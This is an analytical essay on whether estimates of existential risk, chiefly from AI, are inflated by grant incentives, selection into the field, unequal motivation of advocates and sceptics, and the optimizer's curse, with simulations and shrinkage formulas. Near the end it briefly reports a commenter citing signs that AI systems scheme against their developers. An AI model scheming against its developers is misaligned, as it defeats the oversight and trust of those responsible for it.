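
Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, apply for one grant to work on the same risk. Ana thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. The funder gives the money to whoever states the higher number, because the same work removes more risk when the risk is larger. Ben wins if both tell the truth, but Ana can beat him by saying 25%, and he can protect himself by saying 30%. Each has a reason to keep raising the number until it reaches the highest figure the funder would believe, perhaps 40%. Both then report 40%, and the funder can't tell what either of them believes.

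Forecasters on ordinary questions face a penalty for stating a higher probability than they believe. A common penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ana's expected penalty is lowest when she says what she believes. If she believes 2% and says 2%, it is about 0.02. If she says 40%, it is about 0.16, eight times as much.

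Nobody can apply that penalty after an extinction. If humanity survives, someone could in principle score Ana and Ben at the end of the period, but the funder would have spent the money decades earlier. The score would also be weak evidence about who was right, because Ana gave survival a 98% chance and Ben gave it 80%, a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.

Real funders are less naive than the one in the example. They judge the plan and the people as well as the size of the risk, and Open Philanthropy commissioned estimates from its own staff. An applicant gains nothing by inflating a number that the funder will replace with its own. The field is also small, so someone who told a funder 40% and friends 2% might be found out.

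If people commonly overstate the probability of catastrophe to win grants, their estimates should be higher in grant applications than in anonymous surveys, and lower when they expect someone to score their accuracy. The critics discussed below don't compare estimates in this way.

### Whether safety work pays

Overstating a risk makes sense only if high estimates are good for a career. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this in 2025, after the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI, published a critical essay on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One commenter suggested that the founders' financial interests had influenced their reasoning. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that its donations would probably stop if the two men announced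 that the risk of extinction was extremely low. The second commenter disliked such accusations in general and wanted to show how easily they can be made against either side.

Defenders of MIRI answered that AI companies pay far more. One of them said that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies dangerous capabilities, starts on a salary of $310,000 to $460,000, with probably another $500,000 in shares. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could return to industry. A founder of Mechanize might become a billionaire if the company succeeds. One of Mechanize's founders agreed that money was a very weak explanation of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He thought it was a more plausible explanation of his own beliefs from the outside, but said he had formed them before he had any plan to start a company.

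Yudkowsky wrote that he had earned very little in earlier years. A donor had since given him cryptocurrency, separately from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying him to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that making such AI safe might need separate work. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety research would not finish in time. The first change put his funding at risk, which counts in his favour. But he became more alarmed both times, so the changes don't show what would happen to MIRI's income if he became less worried.

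The comparison with AI companies also applies only to people whom those companies would hire. One critic in the thread thought it more informative to compare AI with other charitable work, since people with strong views about malaria or factory farming earn much less from them than people with strong views about AI. That comparison seems right for judging how funders rank causes. High pay in industry makes it unlikely that many engineers go into safety research for the money, but it does much less to rule out that money influences someone who has already decided to work for a charity and is choosing between AI and malaria.

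The sums at stake are also growing. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and Smith names it as one of the two main channels expected for new philanthropy from AI fortunes. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that the new AI multimillionaires will turn to a few organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Low pay in the field's early years is good evidence about its founders' motives, but weak evidence about the motives of people who join now.

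Accusations of self-interest also can't show which side is wrong, because they work equally well against every side. AI developers gain if the public thinks the risk from AI is low, and specialists in nuclear war or climate change gain if it thinks those dangers are high.

### Who joins the field and who leaves

A field can end up with high estimates even if nobody in it has exaggerated or changed their mind. In the invented example below, 1,000 people look into a risk, and those who find it more worrying are more likely to make it their career.

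| Estimate of the risk | People who look into it | Share who join the field | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 1 in 100 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 |

The average estimate is 6.7% among all 1,000 people and about 29% among the 77 who join. A funder who asks only the people working on the problem will get an average more than four times as high as that of everyone who considered it, even if they all answer honestly.

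The gap can widen when doubters leave, a process the pseudonymous blogger titotal calls evaporative cooling in *Motivation gaps* (2024). As the effective altruism movement focuses more on AI, members who doubt the risk feel less at home and drift away, even if the others treat them kindly. Someone who cares about global health can move to a health agency, where all of the money goes to health, and a donor can read a charity evaluator's report and give without getting involved in the movement. The critics who remain agree with their colleagues about most things, so their criticism is more pleasant to hear and less likely to challenge a shared assumption.

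Some doubters may stay but keep quiet. The news feature *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a Washington researcher on AI and biosecurity who spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding. The researcher complained that policymakers had skipped the research on whether there is a risk at all. One person's account can't show how common that fear is, but such fear would keep funders from hearing the doubters' estimates, which are the ones they most need.

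Forum commenters point out that selection also affects the outsiders whom critics treat as neutral. Forecasters who came to believe in a high risk may have left forecasting to work on AI safety, which would lower the average among those who stayed. In the example, the average among the 923 people who don't join falls from 6.7% to 4.9%. That shift is much smaller than the one inside the field, because the field is small compared with the pool it draws from. The objection is stronger for a small group such as superforecasters, where a few departures could change the average noticeably.

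If grants select people who already hold high estimates, then recipients' estimates should have been high before their first grant, people who leave should hold lower estimates than those who stay, and receiving money should not change anyone's estimate. Learning could produce some of the same pattern, because if the evidence for a high risk is good, people who study it for years should end up more worried than people who don't. But if learning is the explanation, estimates should rise with study rather than start high.

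### Paid believers and unpaid sceptics

*Motivation gaps*, an essay by titotal, is mainly about the arguments that reach undecided people. titotal criticizes effective altruism, particularly its claims about AI risk, but concedes that much of the criticism is hostile or lazy and unlikely to persuade a believer. The essay explains why this would be true whether or not the critics were right.

The case begins with a story about a man called Dave, who has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite missionaries knock on his door with glossy brochures and well-prepared arguments. Dave wants to hear the other side, so he waits for atheists to call, but none do. He visits the largest atheist forum he can find and sees bad jokes, insults and a few weak arguments, which the missionaries answer carefully. He concludes that God is probably real.

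titotal, who is an atheist, objects to how Dave got there. People who think that souls are at stake have good reason to go from door to door and to pay scholars to defend the faith. People who don't believe have better things to do, and those who campaign anyway are often angry about something. Dave would therefore have seen the same difference in quality even if there were no God.

The second character, Emily, has just left school and is choosing a career. An advertisement from 80,000 Hours leads her to an article on existential risk from AI. She then finds more articles by full-time researchers, polished videos, and a local group of clever people who are convinced of the danger. When she looks for rebuttals, the top search result contains no argument, and the best-known critics seem more interested in insults and culture wars. She finds a few good objections, but her new friends have professional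 answers to them. She decides that the risk is high and goes into AI policy. titotal thinks she has made the same mistake as Dave.

People who believe AI may kill everyone have a duty to spread the word, while sceptics' beliefs give them no duty to do anything. titotal estimated funding for AI safety at half a billion dollars, spread over dozens of organisations with hundreds of full-time staff, many of whom work on advocacy. He found roughly zero organisations devoted to scepticism about existential risk from AI, and only a handful of people who made much of their income from it.

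Even a funder that reads everything in print and weighs it fairly will find more arguments for a high estimate, and better ones, because more people had the time to write them.

People who doubt a risk can have other motives for arguing against it. Climate change deniers, who on this theory should ignore the issue, have a well-funded movement because fossil fuel companies have revenue to protect and the issue became partisan. Critics may also write out of moral outrage, dislike of particular people, or amusement. titotal admits that the last two motivate much of his own work. Each of these motives tends to make the criticism worse, since partisans hide arguments that help their opponents and people writing for amusement have no need to be fair.

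He says the theory has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound. The people who first warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than those who were unconcerned, and they were right. He also says the theory doesn't explain why effective altruists settled on AI rather than another existential risk, and only partly explains why many AI researchers are worried.

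If titotal is right, the case for low estimates should improve when someone pays capable people to make it. David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave by far the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, offered some support for this in a comment on the essay. He wrote that it took him at least a year to produce anything good about effective altruism, in a job that let him spend half his research time on longtermism. Few sceptics have such a job. titotal also noted that Thorstad's academic paper against the idea of an intelligence explosion drew modest approval and a few comments, while a hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar set off a mass discussion and several follow-up posts.

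The remedies titotal suggested deliberately favour sceptics. He wanted readers to ask how strong the weaker side would look if it also had a hundred full-time advocates, and to give a good sceptical article more prominence than an equally good article by a believer, because it is rarer. He also suggested that funders pay people with no prior stake to study the question, as one project did with superforecasters, whose estimates were well below those of the worried insiders. He thought prizes helped a little but couldn't match a salary, and he had earned nothing from his many sceptical articles. He acknowledged that he would benefit from some of these proposals.

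A commenter called Larks thought that good work on both sides comes from people devoted to inquiry, and that more money would not make an angry critic rigorous. Larks also recalled that the people behind much of the early advocacy on existential risk lost money and status by it. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the critics lack motivation, because some people in the AI business have an immense financial interest in keeping these worries politically weak.

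Larks is probably right that pay doesn't make people careful, but careful people still need time, as Thorstad's year shows. Greenblatt himself acknowledged that publishing well-reasoned arguments might not be a company's best move, because they would draw attention to the risk. Corporate money could therefore balance the lobbying on AI and still leave few careful arguments for a low probability.

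### The charge in politics

titotal expected politics and corporate money to start closing the gap, and within two years the charge had reached the White House. As Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported for *Fortune*, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. In her view the result is a top-down movement that only looks like a grassroots one.

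Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of effective altruist donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He added that some rich people's belief in a risk doesn't make it less serious. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern.

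Sacks has his own interests here, as a venture capitalist who runs his own firm, Craft Ventures, and has long opposed regulation of the technology industry. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, written from the safety side, dismissed his talk of an industrial complex as hallucination. Weiss-Blatt's map is more useful than the slogan because it records who funds whom. But funders who chose people who already shared their views would also produce shared funding and shared language, and many of the groups on her map do not necessarily coordinate with one another. To show that grants raise estimates, a critic would need to know what people believed before they got the money.

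### Causes that compete to be existential

Fields as well as people can gain from high estimates. Advocates of a problem that could kill millions can raise its score on the 80,000 Hours rubric by arguing that it might also end civilisation. If this incentive is real, we would expect fields that seek longtermist money to emphasise their worst cases, and people attached to a field to give higher estimates of its risk than others do.

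One commenter under the forum post *Are we already past the precipice* thought that Toby Ord's estimates, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, had given longtermists a justification for dismissing nuclear war. A 2022 essay, *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, said that attention to the worst kinds of nuclear war was prominent in the movement and argued that the field should try to prevent nuclear war of any kind.

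The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a charity that studies how to feed people if smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. It favours "resilient foods" that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that digest natural gas. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared preparing these foods with research on AGI safety in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. They chose AGI safety because people who work on existential risk already treated it as a top priority, so a more cost-effective cause could be the highest priority.

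They built two versions of their model. One used Denkenberger's own inputs and a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, and the other used inputs from Sandberg. The table gives the average values.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
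| Share of that loss avoided by spending about $100 million on preparation | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of long-term potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |

Both versions combined two estimates for AI. One multiplied a 16% total existential risk over the next century by a 26% share for AI, and the other put the loss from AI directly at 8%. The researchers' weighted average of the two was about 5.4%. They assumed that doubling all work on AI safety would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes and that a researcher's career costs $6 million. They ran the model thousands of times, drawing each input from a range of values, and counted how often food ranked above AI safety.

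| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: advantage over AGI safety | Chance food is better | Sandberg's version: advantage | Chance food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

Much of the advantage comes from neglectedness, because resilient foods had received less than $1 million and the model compared them with AI safety after $3 billion of spending. The stated probabilities also matter a great deal. In the survey version, the expected loss from nuclear war is about 0.25% of humanity's long-term potential each year (0.6% times 42%), roughly 250 times the yearly rate that Ord's figure implies. Sandberg's inputs give about 35 times Ord's rate. The definitions differ, because Denkenberger and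 colleagues count partial and indirect losses, such as worse values in the society that rebuilds. Even so, if the model counted only nuclear war and used Ord's rate instead of Sandberg's, the fourfold advantage for the 100 millionth dollar would become a disadvantage of about nine to one.

The survey is a weak basis for the higher figures. Only eight of 32 researchers answered it. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were among the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues disclosed all this and warned that ALLFED members would probably overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the value of resilient foods. They also left out several routes to nuclear war to avoid claiming too much, and two of the four authors had also published on AGI safety. People attached to the cause did give it high numbers, as the critics would predict, but they did so openly, and selection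 explains the high numbers at least as well as exaggeration does.

In its own summary of Denkenberger and colleagues, ALLFED concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority for work on existential risk. The researchers also make a case for these foods that doesn't depend on views about the far future. Preparing for a 10% fall in food production alone could save lives for $0.20 to $400 each, and they suggest that humanitarian aid budgets could pay for it. The existential argument still helps ALLFED because it lets the group compete for money donors have set aside for existential risks.

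*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by the same researchers, makes a similar comparison. It reports 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss would do more good per dollar than AGI safety. But it also calls AGI safety more important overall and says that AGI safety should receive more money in total, which researchers who only wanted to promote their own cause would have had little reason to add.

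Vasco Grilo, who worked for ALLFED as a contractor but wrote in a personal capacity, is an even clearer counterexample. His *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024) put the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Ord's estimate is about 1.7 million times as high, and the median superforecaster's estimate in a large forecasting tournament was about 600,000 times as high.

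Grilo first multiplied three numbers: a 1.31% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food to feed everyone, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage leads to extinction. The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. He then took the geometric mean of this and a far lower figure based on historical war deaths, which reduced the estimate by a further factor of 93.

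The one-in-a-million figure is the most doubtful. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so he gave humanity the same chance of dying out in a global famine as an average mammal species has in an average year. Luke Oman, a climate scientist Grilo cites, guessed 0.001% to 0.01% for a severe nuclear winter, which is 10 to 100 times higher. But even if we use Oman's upper guess and leave out the historical figure, the risk over a century is only about 5 in a million, far below Ord's 1 in 1,000. The correction therefore doesn't change Grilo's conclusion that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone. The larger disagreement is over whether a war could ruin the long-term future without killing everyone, which his estimate doesn't directly cover.

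Grilo advised donors who want to reduce extinction risk to focus on AI instead of nuclear war. He listed $15.3 million in nuclear grants from funders linked to effective altruism, including $2.88 million to ALLFED, where he worked. He judged all but one of the grants much less cost-effective than the Long-Term Future Fund's latest grants, which went mostly to AI. Donors who took his advice would have had less reason to support ALLFED. A single case can't disprove a general tendency, but this one shows that someone paid to work on a risk can publish a low estimate of it.

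He also gave a low estimate for AI, putting its yearly extinction risk at 0.001%, about a hundredth of Ord's figure. He still ranked AI first because his figure for nuclear war was more than a million times lower. A field can therefore rank first with a low estimate if the estimates for other fields are even lower.

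## The case that the estimates are too uncertain to rank causes by

Even if everyone who estimates existential risks were honest and nobody's salary or cause depended on the answer, some critics would object to giving any single number for a risk like AI, because they think the evidence doesn't support one. Others accept the numbers but argue that when people rank many rough estimates, the risk at the top is probably there partly because it was overestimated.

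### Whether a single number is warranted

A credence implies a single price at which someone would buy or sell a bet, but many people have no such price for an AI catastrophe. Offered a ticket that pays one dollar if the catastrophe happens, they might buy it at a tenth of a cent, sell it at 20 cents, and refuse to trade in between. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and represent it as a range, here 0.1% to 20%. Someone who holds it thinks the evidence gives no good reason to prefer any figure in the range, including the middle one. Hájek and Strasser had a related worry about the precision of Davidson's timelines report.

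When the ranges for two risks overlap, a funder may not be able to tell which grant would do more good. Suppose it puts the risk from AI between 0.1% and 20% and the risk from engineered pandemics between 1% and 3%, and could remove 1% of either risk for the same money. The AI grant might then do 20 times as much good as the pandemic grant, or a thirtieth as much. The funder can still rank asteroids last, because Ord's estimate of one in a million is far below both ranges.

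The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and doubt that estimates of AI risk have any good basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction by AI.

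Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as substitutes for past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

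The remaining basis for estimates is judgement. Superforecasters are trusted on geopolitical questions because of their scores, but scores are almost useless for detecting exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, and then reports 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under the squared penalty described earlier, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, another common way of scoring. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of remote dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

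Under the logarithmic scoring rule, forecasters are penalized heavily for giving a very low probability to an event that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it zero. Forecasters who are undecided between a high figure and a low one therefore have a reason to report the high one.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that an unexplained guess isn't good enough. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include foundations. But their doubts about where the numbers come from apply to foundations too, even though foundations don't have to justify their guesses to voters.

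Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagreed in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), defending probabilities for rare and unique events as useful in general and potentially useful for policy. One benefit is accountability, since people can check who has predicted AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones. The disagreement is over whether skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction, which nobody has a way to test.

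### The choice between grants

A funder that doubts the estimates still has to decide what to do with its money, and keeping it in the bank is one of the options. The funder with two ranges could use a rule that doesn't need a single probability. It will choose pandemics if it compares the worst case for each grant, because 1% is more than 0.1%, and AI if it compares the best cases. It could also split the money.

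Defenders of single numbers reply that such rules only hide a judgement about which risk is larger. That criticism is fair when a funder gives everything to AI, but a funder that splits its money may simply be cautious. A funder that publishes its ranges also lets applicants and critics see how weak the comparison between risks is.

A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also replied that if the forecasts are unreliable, they can't show that the risk is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A funder that applied only Narayanan and Kapoor's test would reject most of the work that matters if the risk is high.

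A funder can also weight each value in its range and take the mean. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, an entrant in the Future Fund's contest, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, and argued that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several powers of ten. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, for example, the mean is about 10%, which describes neither possibility well. But the mean is the right number for a funder that wants to remove as much risk as possible on average. A grant that removes 1% of the risk removes either 0.001 or 0.2 percentage points, and the average of those is 1% of the mean.

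### Why the top-ranked risk is probably an overestimate

Even unbiased estimates can mislead a funder that ranks causes by them. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) illustrates this with two threats.

| | True risk | Estimated risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.25% | 2% | 8 times too high |
| Threat B | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1 times too high |

If threat B is four times as dangerous as threat A but has a lower estimate, a funder that ranks by the estimates puts A first. A large overestimate moves a threat up the list, so the threat at the top is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. This is true even when the funder picks the right threat, because if it had badly underestimated that threat, another would probably have ranked first.

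James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They proved that even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will turn out worse than estimated on average, unless the best option is certain to get the highest estimate. Their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, an EA Forum page, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

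The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The table gives some results from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), again for three options and in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

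When the gap is as large as the typical error, the chooser chooses correctly nearly three-quarters of the time but still expects far too much. The 2006 paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for that row because of a mistake in the simulation.

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate can be disappointed by the result without having chosen badly. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same problem independently, emphasises in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the error is in the inflated estimate of what the choice will achieve. MaxReith, a commenter on titotal's post, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally noisy, a donor can't do better than to pick the highest. The ranking needs correcting only if some estimates are noisier than others, and those for AI and asteroids surely differ in this way.

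An inflated estimate can mislead a funder even when the ranking of causes is right. For example, a funder willing to pay up to $100 million per basis point of risk reduction might approve a grant that a more accurate estimate would have ruled out. It might also take money from global health or animal welfare because of an estimate that is much too high.

### titotal's simulation

titotal wanted to know how large the curse would be for existential risks, where errors are much larger than in most fields. He simulated a researcher who looks at 100 threats, estimates each one and picks the highest.

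In his model, titotal drew the true risks from a power law, in which threats that are ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common, and set the lowest possible risk at 1 in 10 million. He chose this shape because many measures of danger roughly follow it, including deaths from wars and terrorist attacks and the size of earthquakes and wildfires. He acknowledged that those patterns cover small and large events of one kind, whereas his model covers different kinds of threat.

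He then multiplied each true risk by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. He based this spread on how widely experts disagree about such risks. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and he capped estimates at 100%.

In one run, the researcher's top threat had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat's risk by a median factor of about 60,000. titotal reports this factor inconsistently, giving 50,000 in his title and about 100,000 in a later passage on the same settings.

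He repeated the simulation with different numbers of threats. The last column below is a check that leaves out the true risks and gives only the size of the largest error.

| Threats examined | titotal's median overestimate | Typical size of the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 1,200 times |
| 100 | about 100,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 1,000 | about 1 million times | 3 million times |

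The largest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation here is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The main result therefore follows almost entirely from the number of threats and the size of the errors. A researcher who examines more threats finds slightly more dangerous ones, but the estimates rise much faster than the danger.

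The size of the error matters more than anything else in the model. By titotal's rule of thumb, each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation multiplies the overestimate by about 100. If the standard deviation were one order of magnitude instead of two, the top estimate would still be several hundred times too high. But the ranking would be more useful, because the top-ranked threat would be about ten times as dangerous as the one ranked first under the larger errors.

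Caution doesn't remove the problem. When titotal made his researcher underestimate every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the highest estimate was still more than ten times too high. He got an underestimate only when he combined several favourable assumptions, including a list of just ten threats, small errors and a strong bias against predicting doom. When every assumption was unfavourable, the highest estimate was a trillion times too high.

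His most important test for funders compares threats with different amounts of evidence. He gave 50 "grounded" threats estimates with errors of one order of magnitude and 50 "speculative" threats estimates with errors of two, and drew the true risks in both groups from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was really about a quarter as dangerous.

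Ord's estimate for AI is only 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal concluded that someone who accepted both estimates, but thought the one for AI was much less certain, could reasonably believe that nuclear war was the bigger threat. He added that he wasn't telling Ord to rank them that way, since the ranking depends on how certain Ord is of each estimate.

### What the simulation assumes

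titotal's model assumes that true risks follow a power law, which no one can check, and he said this assumption is the most likely reason his argument would be wrong. With his settings, there is only about one chance in 1,000 that any of the 100 threats has a true risk of 1% or more. A commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model excludes genuinely dangerous threats by assumption, so it can't show that AI isn't one.

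titotal had a reason for setting the risks so low. With errors this large, higher true risks would have produced several estimates of 100%, and he wanted a list that looked like Ord's. But if the errors are smaller, the same list fits much higher true risks. The model therefore can't tell us whether AI is a small risk that people have badly overestimated or a large one that they have estimated fairly well.

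The most popular reply, from dan.pandori, was that the choice of parameters fully explains the result. The true risks in the model mostly lie within two orders of magnitude of each other, while the errors span about eight. dan.pandori thought the first range was much too narrow and the second probably too wide. titotal responded with a run in which the top threat's true risk was ten million times the bottom one's and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. dan.pandori was right that the parameters drive the result, but the error remains large even with parameters much more favorable to accurate estimates.

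titotal's use of medians also makes the problem look worse than it is for a funder. On his assumptions, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for combining new evidence with what someone already believed) gives the true risks that could lie behind any estimate. For a threat estimated at 2%, the median true risk is about 4 in 10 million, so the estimate is about 55,000 times too high, in line with the simulation. But a few of the threats that people estimate at 2% really are dangerous, and they raise the mean true risk to about 16 in a million. A funder that multiplies probabilities by values needs the mean, and by that measure the estimate is about 1,300 times too high.

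The same change weakens the case for ranking nuclear war above AI. If the errors are two orders of magnitude for Ord's AI estimate and one order for his nuclear estimate, nuclear war comes out 13 times as dangerous as AI by the median, but only a little more than twice as dangerous by the mean. Slightly smaller errors for AI would put it back above nuclear war.

The simulation also uses the spread of opinions as the size of the error. Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of almost four million, but a funder can average several estimates instead of relying on one reviewer. If 25 people make independent errors that are typically two orders of magnitude, the average of their estimates (on a logarithmic scale) has a typical error of 0.4 orders of magnitude. Among 100 such averages, the largest error would be about tenfold.

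People who worry about existential risk read one another's work, though, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and the mistake doesn't show up as disagreement, so the true error could also be larger than the spread of opinions. The simulation also gives each threat its own independent error. If one mistake, such as too much faith in technological progress, raised every estimate together, it would not change their order. titotal expected correlations between true risks and between errors to make the curse somewhat weaker overall.

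If luck mostly decided which threat ranks first, different groups should also disagree about which one does, yet they keep naming AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. titotal replied that the groups aren't independent. In his account, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom settled on AI early, their followers helped shape effective altruism, and the movement passed the ranking on to everyone else.

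Jack_S found this hard to believe, because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese researchers from quite different traditions also worry about AI, and many people saw the danger before anyone had ranked it or given it a number. Jack_S added that there is now some evidence, such as AI systems' skill at hacking and signs that they scheme against their developers. titotal's history could explain why effective altruists agree with one another, but it explains Hinton's and Bengio's concern much less well. Their concern doesn't support a particular number, however, since someone can have good reasons to take AI seriously and still be wrong about the probability by a factor of 100.

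Several commenters asked whether a funder should spread its money more widely in response. David T thought this followed directly from the curse, since a funder that backs only the top cause has probably backed the one it overestimated most. Another commenter, simon, pointed out that the option that looks best may still be the best bet. MaxReith showed that diversifying helps if each additional person who works on a cause achieves less than the one before, and simon added that a funder that spreads its money over several good options loses less to people who give it inflated numbers, intentionally or not.

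### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

The usual remedy is to adjust each estimate before ranking it. The funder starts from a prior, which is what it would have expected before seeing the estimate, and moves only part of the way towards the estimate. It moves less if the estimate is rough. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler recommended a version of it.

Holden Karnofsky made this case to donors in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66 stars. Under that rule, the first restaurant's rating drops to 3.97 and the second's only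 to 4.70.

For charities there is no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of the prior and of the error. If both follow bell curves, then:

adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose a donor's prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value of a particular action at 10.

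| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In the third row, for example, the error variance is 9, so the adjusted estimate is (0 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.

Karnofsky thought that donors who discounted rough estimates usually discounted them far too little. Suppose a stranger claims that a $10 gift will do a million units of good, with an error of also a million units. A donor who gives the claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values the gift at 100 units and may give the money. The formula values it at about one-millionth of a unit. On these assumptions, a wilder claim deserves less weight than a modest one because the error grows with the claim. Karnofsky had in mind people who told him that charities fighting extinction must be the best to support, since any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

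Toby Ord, a co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates and that his organisation already did so informally. He objected to the shape of the prior, because in some cases neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is right. The shape matters a great deal for existential risk, because if a few actions are enormously more valuable than the rest, a very high estimate should be reduced less than Karnofsky's formula requires. Karnofsky doubted that Giving What We Can was adjusting enough, since it had published rankings that seemed to follow the raw estimates.

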